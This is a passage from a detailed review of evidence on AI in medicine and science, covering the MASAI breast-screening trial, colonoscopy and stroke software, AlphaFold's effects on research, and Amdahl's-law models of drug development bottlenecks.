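The 2.5% figure is best understood as the share of devices whose FDA summary cites a registered trial. A summary describes the evidence at the time of clearance, so it can't include trials that hospitals later start with software they have bought. Abulibdeh and colleagues also searched for papers by device and manufacturer name, but only in combination with words such as "mortality" and "readmission". Hospital researchers might not use those words or name the product in their abstracts.

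The large Swedish trial, MASAI, is almost certainly one of those the audit missed. MASAI tested Transpara, which has FDA approval according to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, and the trial appears in the registry the auditors used. But their breakdown of the 34 trials lists none that took place solely in one country outside the United States, though one trial's location is unknown. The auditors even cite an early MASAI paper in their introduction as an example of AI guiding radiologists.

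The audit's low figure for publications is also easy to misread, because it covers only papers linked to those 34 trials. Lin and colleagues searched for any peer-reviewed research on the 691 devices they studied and found some for 39% of them.

The finding that hardly any devices have evidence on patient outcomes is more secure. Including MASAI would probably not have changed it, because MASAI's main measure is not among the outcomes that Abulibdeh and colleagues counted. Lin and colleagues used different documents and also found only three devices with such evidence. But neither group compared AI devices with similar non-AI devices, so the shortage of evidence may be normal for medical devices. Some of the devices also don't need an outcome trial. For example, the FDA's list includes whole PET scanners with one AI feature, and nobody would expect a trial of whether that feature reduces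 deaths.

Transpara has some of the best evidence in the field, despite apparently counting as untested in the audit. By contrast, hundreds of American hospitals used a program that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, before independent researchers had evaluated it. When they did, using records from 38,455 hospital stays, they found that it missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and that 88% of its alerts were false. The program reads patient records rather than scans, but untested imaging software could fail in the same way.

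### The MASAI trial

The MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) trial ran at four sites in south-west Sweden. Between April 2021 and December 2022, 106,106 women came for screening there, and only 172 declined to take part. After the mammograms had been taken, software randomly assigned the other 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or standard double reading, so neither the women nor the staff who took the images knew which group they were in.

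In the AI group, Transpara gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the mammograms that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10, about 7% of them. The radiologists could see the score from the start, but they examined the images before switching on the software's marks. They were told to recall for further tests any woman whose score was in roughly the top 1%, unless the software had made an obvious mistake. They recalled only 39% of these women, so the radiologists were still making the decisions.

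*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports the main results at screening, and *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports those from the next two years. The table converts both sets of results into numbers per 100,000 women.

| Per 100,000 women screened | With AI | Double reading |
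| --- | --- | --- |
| Readings by radiologists | 115,000 | 207,000 |
| Women recalled for more tests | 2,093 | 1,942 |
| Recalled women who did not have cancer | 1,455 | 1,447 |
| Cancers found at screening | 637 | 496 |
| Interval cancers | 155 | 176 |

Screening found 338 cancers in the AI group and 262 in the other group, an increase of 29% (95% confidence interval 9 to 51%). The number of false alarms was almost the same in both groups. Radiologists made 44% fewer readings in the AI group. The percentage of time saved could be larger or smaller, but the reduction is big enough to matter because breast radiologists are scarce in many countries.

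Detection also increased in non-randomised studies. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*, a review, reports that it rose from 7.0 to 8.2 cancers per 1,000 women in Denmark's national programme, and was 6.7 with AI compared with 5.7 without it in a German study of 463,094 women. Other factors could have contributed to these increases of about 17%, but they suggest that the benefit isn't limited to Sweden or to one product. But Hernström and colleagues cite two studies, one Swedish and one Hungarian, in which adding AI in other ways increased detection by only 4 to 5%, so how a clinic uses the software may matter as much as which software it buys.

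MASAI's results may not fully apply in other places. Ignacio Miranda Gómez, a breast radiologist in Barcelona quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* (2026), points out that the trial covered one country, one AI system, one type of mammography machine and fairly experienced radiologists. The reduction in readings also depends on double reading, and in the United States one radiologist usually reads each mammogram, so there is usually no second reading to remove. The final results came out in January 2026, nearly five years after the first women were screened, and apply to a version of the software from 2021 or earlier.

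### Interval cancers

The trial's main measure was the rate of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a screening that found nothing, either before the next screening round or within two years. Radiologists missed some of these cancers on the mammogram, while others grew quickly after it. Interval cancers tend to be more aggressive than cancers found at screening. If one radiologist with AI missed cancers that a second radiologist would have caught, the rate of interval cancers should rise.

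Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports 82 interval cancers in the AI group and 93 in the other group, or 1.55 and 1.76 per 1,000 women. The AI group had about one fewer interval cancer for every 4,700 women screened.

The university described this as 12% fewer interval cancers, which is correct for the two groups in the trial. However, the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more. In absolute terms, that is between 70 fewer and 28 more interval cancers per 100,000 women, according to figures in The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*. If AI had no effect, a difference at least this large would still occur by chance in about 41% of such trials. Headlines such as AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows* nonetheless presented the difference as an effect of the software.

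The trial was designed to test whether AI-supported screening is non-inferior to double reading, meaning that it increases interval cancers by less than a margin chosen in advance, in this case 20%. It met this standard because the upper end of the confidence interval was an 18% increase. To show that AI reduces interval cancers, the whole interval would have had to lie below zero. The trial therefore provides good evidence that clinics can drop the second reading for most mammograms without a large increase in missed cancers, but the data are still compatible with an increase of, for example, 10%.

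The AI group had fewer interval cancers that were large (38 compared with 48) or of the more aggressive subtypes (43 compared with 59). These differences would be important if real, but Gommers and colleagues present them only as descriptions. Even the larger difference, in aggressive subtypes, is compatible with chance, since its 95% confidence interval runs from about half as many cancers in the AI group to 8% more.

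Transpara correctly classified about half of interval cancers in earlier tests, which might have suggested a bigger effect. The effect may have been smaller because a high score doesn't help if the radiologist looks at the marked spot, sees nothing wrong and sends the woman home.

At the Swedish rates, a trial would need more than a million women for an 80% chance of confirming a 12% reduction. England launched a trial of AI-assisted screening in November 2026 that will involve nearly 700,000 women over three years, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026). Recruitment has begun. England screens women every three years, compared with every 18 months to two years in Sweden, which leaves more time for interval cancers to appear. The trial could therefore nearly settle the question if the researchers follow the women for long enough.

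### Overdiagnosis and deaths

Finding more cancers is not always good for patients. *High risk score of breast cancer by artificial intelligence (AI)* defines overdiagnosis as the detection of cancers that would never have become apparent in a woman's lifetime without screening. A woman with such a cancer may have surgery, radiotherapy or drugs she did not need.

MASAI did not measure overdiagnosis, but its results give reason for concern. Counting cancers found at screening and interval cancers together, the AI group had 420 and the control group had 355. Because of random assignment, the groups should have had nearly equal amounts of underlying cancer, and a gap of 65 would arise by chance only about 2% of the time. Most of the extra cancers were therefore probably either tumours that would otherwise have been found after the two-year follow-up, which screening is meant to catch early,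 or tumours that would never have been found, which are cases of overdiagnosis.

The trial's sensitivity result can't distinguish between finding more harmful cancers and finding more harmless ones. Sensitivity, the share of known cancers that screening caught, rose from 73.8% to 80.5%, which was statistically significant. But if AI had found exactly the same cancers as double reading, plus 65 harmless ones, sensitivity would still have risen to about 78% without any benefit to patients.

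The types of cancer give some indication of whether the extra cancers were overdiagnosed. Of these, 53 were invasive, meaning they had grown into the surrounding tissue, and 23 were in situ, meaning they had not. In situ cancers are a common source of overdiagnosis, particularly low-grade ones, which look the least abnormal under a microscope. The AI group had no more low-grade cancers of the main in situ type than the other group, and 12 of the 21 extra cancers of that type were high-grade. AI also found 16 triple-negative cancers, an aggressive invasive kind, compared with 6 in the other group. An expert panel concluded in *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* that the pattern suggests a benefit rather than overdiagnosis.

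That may well be right, but 33 of the 53 extra invasive cancers were grade I, the lowest grade, and these usually grow slowly. Later screening rounds would be more informative than tumour types, because if AI merely found the cancers earlier, the total in the double-reading group should gradually catch up.

The trial also did not measure deaths from breast cancer, which would take many more years of follow-up. Live Science's *'A second set of eyes'* described the trial as the first to show that AI improves outcomes for breast cancer patients, a claim that goes beyond the data. There is a reasonable indirect argument that AI will save some lives, since ordinary mammography screening has reduced breast cancer deaths and AI-supported screening finds more small tumours that have not yet spread to the lymph nodes. But the size of the effect depends on how many of those tumours would have become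 dangerous before the next screening, which is still unknown.

### Colonoscopy and stroke

Colonoscopy has the next best evidence. The doctor guides a camera through the bowel and removes any adenomas, benign growths that can turn into cancer. Detection software highlights possible growths on the video as they appear. The standard measure of a doctor's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

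Sánchez describes two randomised trials in which the software raised the adenoma detection rate, the share of patients in whom doctors find at least one adenoma. The rate rose from 40.4% to 54.8% in a multicentre trial of 685 patients, and from 20.3% to 29.1% in a trial of 1,058.

These are large improvements, but the adenoma detection rate is a surrogate outcome, and neither trial measured how many patients later developed or died of bowel cancer. In the first trial, the extra adenomas were mainly under 10 mm. Most adenomas that small never become cancer, so the benefit is probably smaller than the rise in detection suggests. Removing them also takes time, and patients may need more frequent check-ups.

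In stroke care, AI imaging software could help by speeding up treatment. When a clot blocks a large artery in the brain, doctors can often remove it with a catheter, but the patient loses brain tissue while waiting. Four comprehensive stroke centres tested software that detects these blockages on scans and alerts the whole team through a messaging app. The centres started using it at different, randomly chosen times. Among 243 treated patients, the procedure began about 11 minutes sooner with the software.

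Faster treatment should leave fewer patients disabled, but the trial was too small to test that. It also can't separate the software's effect from that of the messaging app, which might have saved several minutes even if a person had sent the alert.

Randomised trials have shown that AI can help doctors find more cancers and adenomas, reduce the number of readings in breast screening, and speed up stroke treatment. The trials tested AI in use, with real patients and working doctors, and compared it with a good baseline. But none has shown that AI helps patients live longer, avoid cancer or have less disability.

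### Misleading advice and loss of skill

Doctors who work with AI may also do worse when it is wrong or absent. In an experiment Sánchez describes, 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. Very experienced radiologists chose the correct category 82% of the time when the suggestion was right, but only 46% of the time when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 80% and 20%.

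AI software can also mislead readers by failing to mark a cancer. Ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI. For cancers that the software did not mark, their median detection rate was 71% without the software and 39% with it.

Both experiments exaggerate the problem, because the researchers deliberately included far more errors than radiologists would meet in practice, and no real patient depended on the answers. MASAI provides a better estimate of the overall effect. Some radiologists in that trial must also have trusted a low score too much and missed a cancer. Any such cancers that surfaced within two years are among the AI group's 82 interval cancers, but that group still had no more interval cancers than the control group. AI's help therefore seems to have at least made up for the harm.

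A study from Poland raised the possibility of a more lasting effect. At four endoscopy centres that had introduced AI for some colonoscopies, researchers compared the colonoscopies that the same 19 experienced doctors did without AI before and after its introduction. The doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%) in the three months before and 145 of 648 (22.4%) in the three months after. The drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) is unlikely to be due to chance.

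It is less clear that AI caused the decline. The researchers did not assign doctors or patients at random, and the two groups of patients were examined in different months. The centres may, for example, have started to use AI for the patients most likely to have adenomas, leaving fewer to find in the others. The researchers still found a decline after adjusting for some differences between patients, but they could adjust only for what they had measured. Even if AI did cause the decline, the study can't show whether the doctors lost skill or paid less attention, or whether they would recover after a few weeks without AI.

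A decline of this size would not cancel out the benefit while the software is running, because the randomised trials found gains of 9 to 14 points. But patients would be worse off when the software was down or their doctor moved to a hospital without it.

Loss of skill could also distort trials. If doctors who are used to AI do worse without it, comparing their work with and without AI will make the software look better than it is. MASAI could have had this problem, because the same 16 radiologists read mammograms for both groups, rolling a die before each session to decide which. Without AI, they found 5.1 cancers per 1,000 women in the interim analysis of the first 80,033 women and 5.0 over the whole trial, which implies a rate of roughly 4.5 for the women who joined last. A drop this small could easily be chance, but a future trial could test for loss of skill by having some radiologists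 never use the software.

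## Studies of what researchers did after AlphaFold's release

Nobody has run a randomized trial of giving scientists AlphaFold, like the MASAI trial of breast-screening software. But the way Google DeepMind released AlphaFold's predictions created a natural experiment, in which an outside event affects some cases much more than others. In July 2021 the company put predicted structures for 365,000 proteins online for free, including almost all human proteins. It added about 560,000 more that December, and by July 2022 the database covered more than 200 million.

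AlphaFold's release was sudden, and few biologists had expected such accurate predictions, so they could hardly have planned their earlier research around it. The predictions added little for proteins whose structures laboratories had already measured, but for most proteins they provided the first structure anyone had seen. Economists can therefore compare how research on the two groups changed after 2021. The difference is a fair estimate of AlphaFold's effect if research on both groups would otherwise have grown at the same rate.

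This comparison can detect a shift in research between the groups, but not a change in the total. Suppose biologists published 100 papers a year on each group before the release, and afterward published 90 on the proteins with an earlier structure and 110 on those without one. Research on the proteins without an earlier structure would have risen by 22% relative to the other group, although the total would still be 200 papers a year.

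### Basic research on newly predicted proteins

Hill and Stein (2026), in *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, made this comparison for 546,646 proteins in Swiss-Prot, a database whose curators link each protein to the most informative papers about it. Hill and Stein counted the papers linked to each protein from 2017 to 2024, excluding those that reported structures. Before the release, only 8% of the proteins had an experimental structure, and those proteins had about nine times as many papers each as the rest. Hill and Stein therefore compared growth rates instead of the number of extra papers. The two groups' paper counts had grown at similar rates before 2021.

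After the release, research on proteins without an earlier structure rose by 16 to 25% relative to research on proteins that already had one. The figure depends on how Hill and Stein counted papers about several proteins. By 2024 the relative increase was 35 to 40%. The increase appeared in five of the six largest categories of research, including how proteins work and how they are involved in disease.

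One of the papers in the database concerns fertilisation in zebrafish. Andrea Pauli's laboratory knew that Bouncer, a protein on the egg, was essential, but not how it recognised sperm. AlphaFold's predicted structure for Tmem81, a little-known sperm protein, led the team to suspect that Tmem81 forms a complex with two other sperm proteins and that Bouncer recognises this complex. Further experiments supported the idea.

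The increase is only relative. In Hill and Stein's broadest count, the average number of papers per year in the database fell by about 39% for proteins with an earlier structure and 29% for the rest, probably because curators take years to add new papers. If they add papers on little-known proteins sooner, that would produce part of the apparent shift.

Hill and Stein also found that by 2024, papers on proteins without an earlier structure cited AlphaFold about 50% more often than papers on proteins with one, which supports the idea that AlphaFold caused the shift. But only about 2% of all the papers cited it. If AlphaFold caused the whole increase, at least one in seven papers since 2022 on proteins without an earlier structure would exist only because of AlphaFold, far more than the share that cite it. Many biologists may look up a structure without citing the source, and papers that used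 AlphaFold may have led to others that didn't. Even so, the gap is large enough to suggest that something else may have contributed.

In a second test, Hill and Stein compared proteins just above and below the minimum length for inclusion in AlphaFold's database, none of which had an earlier structure. This avoids comparing well-known proteins with obscure ones. Research on the proteins with predictions grew much faster, but the estimate for 2024 ranges from a doubling to a 200-fold increase, so it is useful only as evidence of the direction of the effect.

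### Experimental work continued

After removing near-duplicates and coronavirus proteins, Hill and Stein found almost no change in how many structures laboratories deposited in the Protein Data Bank between 2017 and early 2024. This suggests that AlphaFold did not replace many of the expensive experiments that determine structures. Papers reporting the structures also kept appearing in *Cell*, *Nature* and *Science* at about the same rate. Most of the structures deposited near the end of the period came from data that laboratories had collected after AlphaFold's release, so they weren't just finishing old projects.

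Some of the experiments may not have been worth doing. Structural biologists have spent years learning these methods and may be reluctant to give them up. But experiments can show things that AlphaFold often misses, such as the shape a protein takes when a drug binds to it.

AlphaFold changed how laboratories worked by giving crystallographers predicted structures to use as starting models for interpreting X-ray data. Among proteins with no similar structure in the archive, the share of crystal structures solved from a starting model rose by 21 percentage points, from just under half. By early 2024, more than half of the starting models used for proteins without a close relative in the archive were AlphaFold predictions. This is good evidence that AlphaFold made some experiments easier, although the total number of experiments didn't rise.

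### No clear change in early drug research

Hill and Stein then looked at ChEMBL, a public database of experiments that test whether small molecules bind to particular proteins. These tests are an early step in finding a drug. The number of tests on proteins without an earlier structure rose by 2% relative to proteins that had one, but the increase was not statistically significant.

The data can't rule out a substantial effect, though. The standard error implies a 95% confidence interval from about 22% fewer tests to 34% more, so drug research could have shifted as much as basic research did. Drug companies also keep many of their results private, and three years is a short time for a newly predicted structure to become the basis of a drug project.

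One possible explanation for a small effect is that biologists still know too little about what the newly predicted proteins do in the body. A company won't look for a molecule to block a protein until it has some reason to think that blocking it would help patients. Hill told Kellogg Insight in *What Happens When AI Transforms a Specialized Field Overnight?* (2026) that predicting structures is "only one piece of a very large puzzle." Hill and Stein think this explanation is more likely than another, that laboratories had already solved the structures of most proteins that drugs could act on. They doubt the second explanation because a programme at the US National Institutes of Health estimates that up to 4,500 proteins could be drug targets, and approved drugs act on only about 15% of them.

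### Did experimenters explore more?

Researchers disagree about whether AlphaFold led laboratories to determine structures of less familiar proteins. Sun, Choi and Yin (2026), in *AI predictions and the expansion of scientific frontiers*, analysed 245,396 structures in the Protein Data Bank. They counted a structure as novel if nobody had deposited one for a closely similar protein at least a year earlier. The share of novel structures had been falling by 1.2 percentage points a year, but the decline stopped after AlphaFold's release. By late 2024 the share was 4.4 points higher than it would have been if the decline had continued.

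The change was concentrated among proteins that AlphaFold predicts with high confidence and in papers that cite AlphaFold, as one would expect if AlphaFold caused it. Structures from those papers fitted the experimental data somewhat less well on average because the laboratories had worked with poorer X-ray data, probably from harder proteins. Other things also changed in these years, including the return to laboratories after the pandemic, and the old trend might have changed even without AlphaFold.

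Mohnen and Gans (2026), in *How AI Impacts the Quest for Knowledge*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion from the same archive. They compared proteins by how much of each AlphaFold predicts with high confidence. Deposits for fully covered proteins rose by 41%, but the increase came from additional structures of already solved proteins, which rose by 64%. First structures of unsolved proteins didn't increase, and they tended to resemble known structures more closely. Entirely new folds became less common.

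The studies disagree partly because they made different comparisons. Sun and colleagues compared the whole field with its own past, while Mohnen and Gans compared well-predicted proteins with poorly predicted ones. Mohnen and Gans also followed a fixed list of about 530,000 proteins, so they could have missed new work on other proteins. But this may not explain all of the disagreement, because Sun and colleagues found the change specifically among well-predicted proteins. Hill and Stein found that the average confidence of AlphaFold's predictions for the proteins in new experiments barely changed. They also cite an analysis by Jerry Qian that found biologists moved away from well-predicted proteins. AlphaFold's effect on which structures laboratories determine is therefore unsettled.

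Further structures of known proteins can still be valuable. Mohnen and Gans found that more of these structures showed a protein in a new shape or with another molecule attached, both of which AlphaFold2 handles poorly. But later AI models will learn from the archive of protein structures, so fewer new folds would leave gaps in their training data.

Findings are more consistent for biologists who use structures but don't determine them. Sun and colleagues used software to find gene names in 2.89 million papers, then compared papers that seemed to use structural knowledge with those that didn't. By 2025, the first group's share of work on genes without an experimental structure had risen by about 5 percentage points relative to the second. This method doesn't depend on Swiss-Prot's curators, so the finding makes it less likely that delays in adding papers to Swiss-Prot explain Hill and Stein's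 result.

### The Innovation Growth Lab evaluation

In *AI in Science*, Ampudia Vicente and Richardson (2025) compared researchers and papers rather than proteins. They work for the Innovation Growth Lab, a policy research group. Google DeepMind supported the work, but the group kept control of the methods and conclusions.

The study compared researchers who built on AlphaFold with a baseline of ordinary structural biology. It also compared researchers who built on other highly cited advances in the field from the same period, some based on AI and some not, with the same baseline. Researchers counted as building on AlphaFold if their work cited it, directly or through other papers. This probably overstates how many used it.

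| Outcome | AlphaFold, compared with ordinary structural biology | Other recent advances |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Experimental structures deposited by researchers | 45 to 49% more | Smaller increase on almost every measure |
| Papers published per researcher | 2.5% more | Mostly similar |
| Citations per paper | 29% more | Similar |
| Chance that a patent cites the paper | 37% higher | Similar |
| Chance that a clinical article cites the paper | About twice as high | Just over half as large an increase for other protein-prediction methods |
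| Chance that a clinical article cites the researcher's work | No significant change | No significant change |

AlphaFold's users also tended to deposit structures that were less like known ones. This agrees with Sun and colleagues' findings, at least for the people who adopted the tool.

The first row can be consistent with Hill and Stein's finding that the total number of structures hardly changed. Sun and colleagues report that papers citing AlphaFold accounted for about a fifth of the structures deposited in 2024. If AlphaFold had raised those laboratories' output by 47% and left everyone else's unchanged, the total would have risen by only about 7%, which would be easy to miss in quarterly figures. Alternatively, more productive laboratories may have been quicker to adopt AlphaFold. Ampudia Vicente and Richardson matched researchers with similar publication histories, but they could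 not match them on factors such as money or ambition.

### How the comparison group changes the message

Hassabis, Jumper and colleagues (2025) summarise the evaluation in *AlphaFold*, an anniversary article from Google DeepMind. They write that AlphaFold's users submitted over 40% more "novel experimental protein structures". This combines two separate findings, since the 45 to 49% increase was in all experimental structures, not just unusual ones. They add that research linked to AlphaFold is twice as likely as "typical works in structural biology" to be cited in a clinical article, and clearly more likely to be cited in a patent.

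These statements about clinical articles and patents are correct, but they leave out the comparison with other advances. *AI and science are colliding. How will they fuse?* (Richardson, 2026) describes the same results as "only a moderate and mixed impact" on applied innovation, because other advances often did about as well.

Papers that use AlphaFold could be cited in patents more often than ordinary papers even if AlphaFold had no particular advantage for inventors. For example, the best-funded laboratories may adopt new methods first, and their papers may be more likely to be cited whichever new method they use. Comparing AlphaFold with other new methods removes some of this bias. This is a demanding test, however, because the other methods were among the most influential in the field and some had been available for longer, so AlphaFold could be very useful even if it only matched them.

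Estimates of AlphaFold's reach also depend on which papers are counted. Hassabis and colleagues report more than three million users of the database in over 190 countries, including over a million in low- and middle-income countries. They also say that more than 35,000 papers have cited AlphaFold and more than 200,000 have "incorporated elements" of AlphaFold2 in their methods. The second number can be larger because it includes papers that build on AlphaFold indirectly, through other papers. Ampudia Vicente and Richardson found nearly 41,000 papers that cite AlphaFold directly, including about 28,000 that cite it for their methods.

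Ampudia Vicente and Richardson put AlphaFold's network of direct and indirect citations at almost 681,000 papers. The network for the other AI-based advances is not much smaller, at 612,000, although those advances had more time to accumulate citations. AlphaFold's influence was still growing in early 2025, while that of the others had levelled off.

Hassabis and colleagues say that over 30% of AlphaFold-related research aims to understand disease better, but don't explain how they counted it. Their figure is hard to reconcile with that of Ampudia Vicente and Richardson, who used the subject labels that medical librarians give to papers. They found that 9% of the papers citing AlphaFold directly and 15% of those linked indirectly concerned a disease, compared with about 24% for structural biology in general.

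### From citations to patients

Ampudia Vicente and Richardson found 267 clinical articles that cited a paper building directly on AlphaFold, and 5,758 that cited a paper with an indirect link to it. They count observational studies and work on patients' tissue samples as clinical articles, as well as trials. These counts don't measure benefit to patients, because an article might mention the earlier paper only once, in its introduction, and a trial counts whether or not the drug worked.

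Deposited structures are also several steps from a treatment. AlphaFold2 helped reveal the structure of apoB100, the main protein in "bad" cholesterol, and Hassabis and colleagues say this gives drug researchers the detail needed to design new heart therapies. Even if they are right, someone still has to design such a drug and show in trials that it prevents heart attacks. Even then, a citation of AlphaFold would not show whether the drug would have been developed just as soon without it.

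The data could equally understate the benefit, because a company that uses a prediction to drop a bad drug project early may save years of work without publishing anything. Richardson suggests that five years may be too short to see the applications, and that AlphaFold covers only a small part of drug development.

### Studies of AI across science

AlphaFold is unusually easy to study because it does one well-defined task and was released all at once. Studies of AI across science use cruder measures, such as whether a paper mentions AI. Ampudia Vicente and Richardson cite research showing that the share of papers mentioning AI rose from 5% in 2020 to over 8% in 2022. They also cite studies in which papers using AI received more citations and were more likely to be among the top 5% in their field. Some of this difference could reflect the topic's popularity rather than better science.

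*Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* (2026), by Qianyue Hao, James Evans and colleagues, analysed about 41 million papers in the natural sciences. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who didn't and received nearly five times as many citations. But research that used AI covered, as a whole, a range of topics about 5% narrower than research that didn't, and papers that cited the same AI study were less likely to engage with one another than papers that cited the same non-AI study.

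Both findings could be true if AI helps most where there is already plenty of data. Scientists who move to such fields may each publish more, while scientists as a group neglect questions with little data. But the threefold difference in output is far too large to credit to AI alone, since productive scientists with large teams are probably more likely to use it. The study also mixes narrow tools with large language models, so it can't show the effect of either one separately.

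AlphaFold may be an exception to the narrowing. Sun and colleagues suggest that the effect depends on where a tool adds the most information, and AlphaFold added the most for proteins whose structures nobody had solved.

It is also unclear which scientists gain most. *AI-qualizing Science* (Divakaruni, Bares and Phalippou, 2025) found that AlphaFold benefited researchers at lower-ranked universities. But Hill and Stein cite a study by Zhengyi Yu in which highly productive structural biologists were more likely to adopt AlphaFold, which widened the citation gap between them and their colleagues.

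### The disowned materials study

In late 2024 one paper seemed to provide the evidence that all these studies lack. *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation*, by Aidan Toner-Rodgers, then a doctoral student in economics at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), described a large American company that gave 1,018 of its scientists an AI tool for designing materials. The company supposedly introduced the tool to different teams at randomly chosen times. According to the paper, scientists with the tool discovered 44% more materials and filed 39% more patents, and the company developed 17% more product prototypes.

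If the data had been sound, this would have been much stronger evidence than citation counts. Random timing would have ruled out the possibility that better scientists adopted the tool first, and the results covered products as well as predictions. Newspapers covered the paper, other researchers cited it, and the prominent MIT economists Daron Acemoglu and David Autor praised it.

In January 2025 a computer scientist with experience in materials science raised doubts about the paper with Acemoglu and Autor, who took them to MIT. After an internal review, MIT announced in May that it had no confidence in the data or the findings, and it asked for the paper to be removed from the preprint site. MIT said that the author had left but declined to explain what the review had found, citing student privacy.

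The paper's wide citation shows how much people wanted a clean experiment on AI in research, and how little other evidence of that kind existed. The company was anonymous and its data were confidential, so readers could not check the results. Given MIT's decision, the 44% figure should carry no weight in estimates of how much AI tools help materials companies, though the decision is not evidence that the tools fail there. The results of the AlphaFold studies are less dramatic and some of them conflict, but the studies rely mainly on public databases that other researchers can download and reanalyse.

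## Models of experimental bottlenecks

AlphaFold cut the time needed to get a protein structure from months to minutes, yet Hill and Stein found no clear increase in early drug research on proteins with newly predicted structures. Simple models of research help explain how a large speedup at one step can add little to overall progress.

### Amdahl's law

In 1967 the computer scientist Gene Amdahl argued that speeding up one part of a computation saves, at most, the time that part takes. The same arithmetic applies to research. If a share p of a project's time becomes s times faster and nothing else changes, the whole project becomes faster by a factor of

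1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

If a tool speeds up a fraction p of a project by a factor of s, the whole project can't speed up by more than a factor of 1/(1 − p), however large s gets. *Between Spark and Silicon* (2026), a paper on chip design, gives the example of a project in which writing the design takes 20% of the time. A tool that writes designs 20 times faster speeds up the project by a factor of only 1.235, and an infinitely fast one by 1.25.

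People agree on the arithmetic but put very different values on p, and the two values below are assumed rather than measured. Blekhman, in *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)*, supposes that reading the literature and forming hypotheses take 5% of a research project, so making both 100 times faster saves less than 5% of the time. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) supposes that 90% of scientific work is routine and AI could speed all of it up, which limits the overall speedup to ten times. That would match the forecast by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, that AI could compress 50 to 100 years of biology into five to ten.

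### A drug's timeline

There are reasonable estimates of how long each stage of drug development takes. *Drug Development* (Sertkaya and Berger, 2024), a report for the US health department, gives average durations across all types of disease. Companies often start one phase before the previous one has finished, so the table shows the time from the start of each stage to the start of the next.

| Stage | Months | Share of total |
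| --- | --- | --- |
| Discovery and animal studies | 31.2 | 27% |
| Phase 1 | 16.6 | 14% |
| Phase 2 | 27.2 | 23% |
| Phase 3 | 25.9 | 22% |
| FDA review | 16.2 | 14% |
| Total | 117.1 | 100% |

Amdahl's law then gives the effect of speeding up different stages:

| Change | New total in months | Speed-up |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Discovery and animal studies ten times faster | 89 | 1.3 |
| Discovery and animal studies take no time | 86 | 1.4 |
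| Trials take half as long | 82 | 1.4 |
| Both of the above: no discovery time, trials half as long | 51 | 2.3 |
| No discovery time, all trials finished in one year | 28 | 4.2 |

Even a perfect discovery tool would therefore save less time than halving the length of the trials. The ceiling of 1.4 is also generous, because the first stage includes animal studies, which better predictions may not shorten.

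Other estimates shift the ceiling, but not enough to change the conclusion. RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, cites an average of 10.5 years from phase 1 to approval, which would lower the ceiling to about 1.25. With Sertkaya and Berger's trial times, the ceiling would rise to 1.8 if discovery took six years, the top of Santoro's range.

The last row of the table is based on Amodei's suggestion in an interview that trials might take one year once AI designs better drugs. This is partly right, because a trial of a drug with twice the effect needs only about a quarter as many patients. But each patient still has to take the drug for just as long before anyone can see whether it works. The geneticist Ruxandra Teslo, in *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials*, replies that a lack of intelligence is rarely the biggest barrier to progress.

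So far, clinical development has been getting slower, with its average length rising from 8.9 years in 2024 to 10 in 2025, according to IQVIA figures in Applied Clinical Trials' *Clinical Trials Day and the Changing Equation of R&D Success* (2026). Enrolling patients took 16.3 months, up from 14.9. A better molecule does not shorten the gaps between trials, which grew by three months according to the IQVIA Institute's *Global R&D Trends 2026* (2026).

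Amdahl's law assumes that steps happen one after another and only once. In real projects, steps overlap and are often repeated, and a company with a faster discovery tool can start more projects. The law describes how long patients wait for a given drug, but it doesn't account for how many drugs they eventually get.

### Why failures matter as much as time

Sertkaya and Berger estimate that 8.5% of the drug candidates that enter laboratory and animal studies reach the market. A company therefore needs about 12 candidates for each approved drug, but fewer than two of them reach phase 3.

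Early work is more important than the timeline suggests. It accounts for only 7% of direct spending on a drug that succeeds, but for 40% of the expected cost per approved drug, which includes the failures and the cost of tying up money for years. A tool that made early work free could in principle cut that expected cost by 40%.

Santoro's trial costs suggest that better odds in phase 2 would also make each approved drug much cheaper. Faster discovery can improve those odds only if it also produces better candidates, which depends on how well laboratory tests predict what happens in patients.

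### Scannell and Bosley's model

Between 1950 and 2010, the number of new drugs per billion dollars of research spending, adjusted for inflation, halved about every nine years. Researchers call this decline Eroom's law, after Moore's law with "Moore" spelled backwards. It happened even though research tools improved greatly. During the 1980s and 1990s, for example, the number of drug-like molecules a chemist could make in a year rose perhaps 800-fold.

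*When Quality Beats Quantity* (Scannell and Bosley, 2016) offers an explanation based on a model in which every drug candidate has a score on a laboratory test and a true result in patients. The correlation between the two, called predictive validity, is 0 for a useless test and 1 for a perfect one. A company takes forward only the candidates with the highest scores, so it can be choosier if it screens more of them.

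Suppose 1% of all candidates would work in patients, and both the scores and the results follow a bell curve. The chance that a chosen candidate works is then:

| Correlation between test and patients | Company picks the top 1 in 1,000 | Company picks the top 1 in 10,000 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 2% | 3% |
| 0.4 | 14% | 21% |
| 0.5 | 23% | 35% |
| 0.8 | 72% | 91% |

With a correlation of 0.4, screening ten times as many candidates raises the chance of success from 14% to 21%. Improving the correlation to 0.5 raises the chance to 23% without extra screening. Scannell and Bosley found that such an improvement in correlation also helped more than tenfold screening over much of the range they examined, and they think most drug researchers would regard a change of 0.1 as too small to notice. With a very poor test, screening more candidates barely helps.

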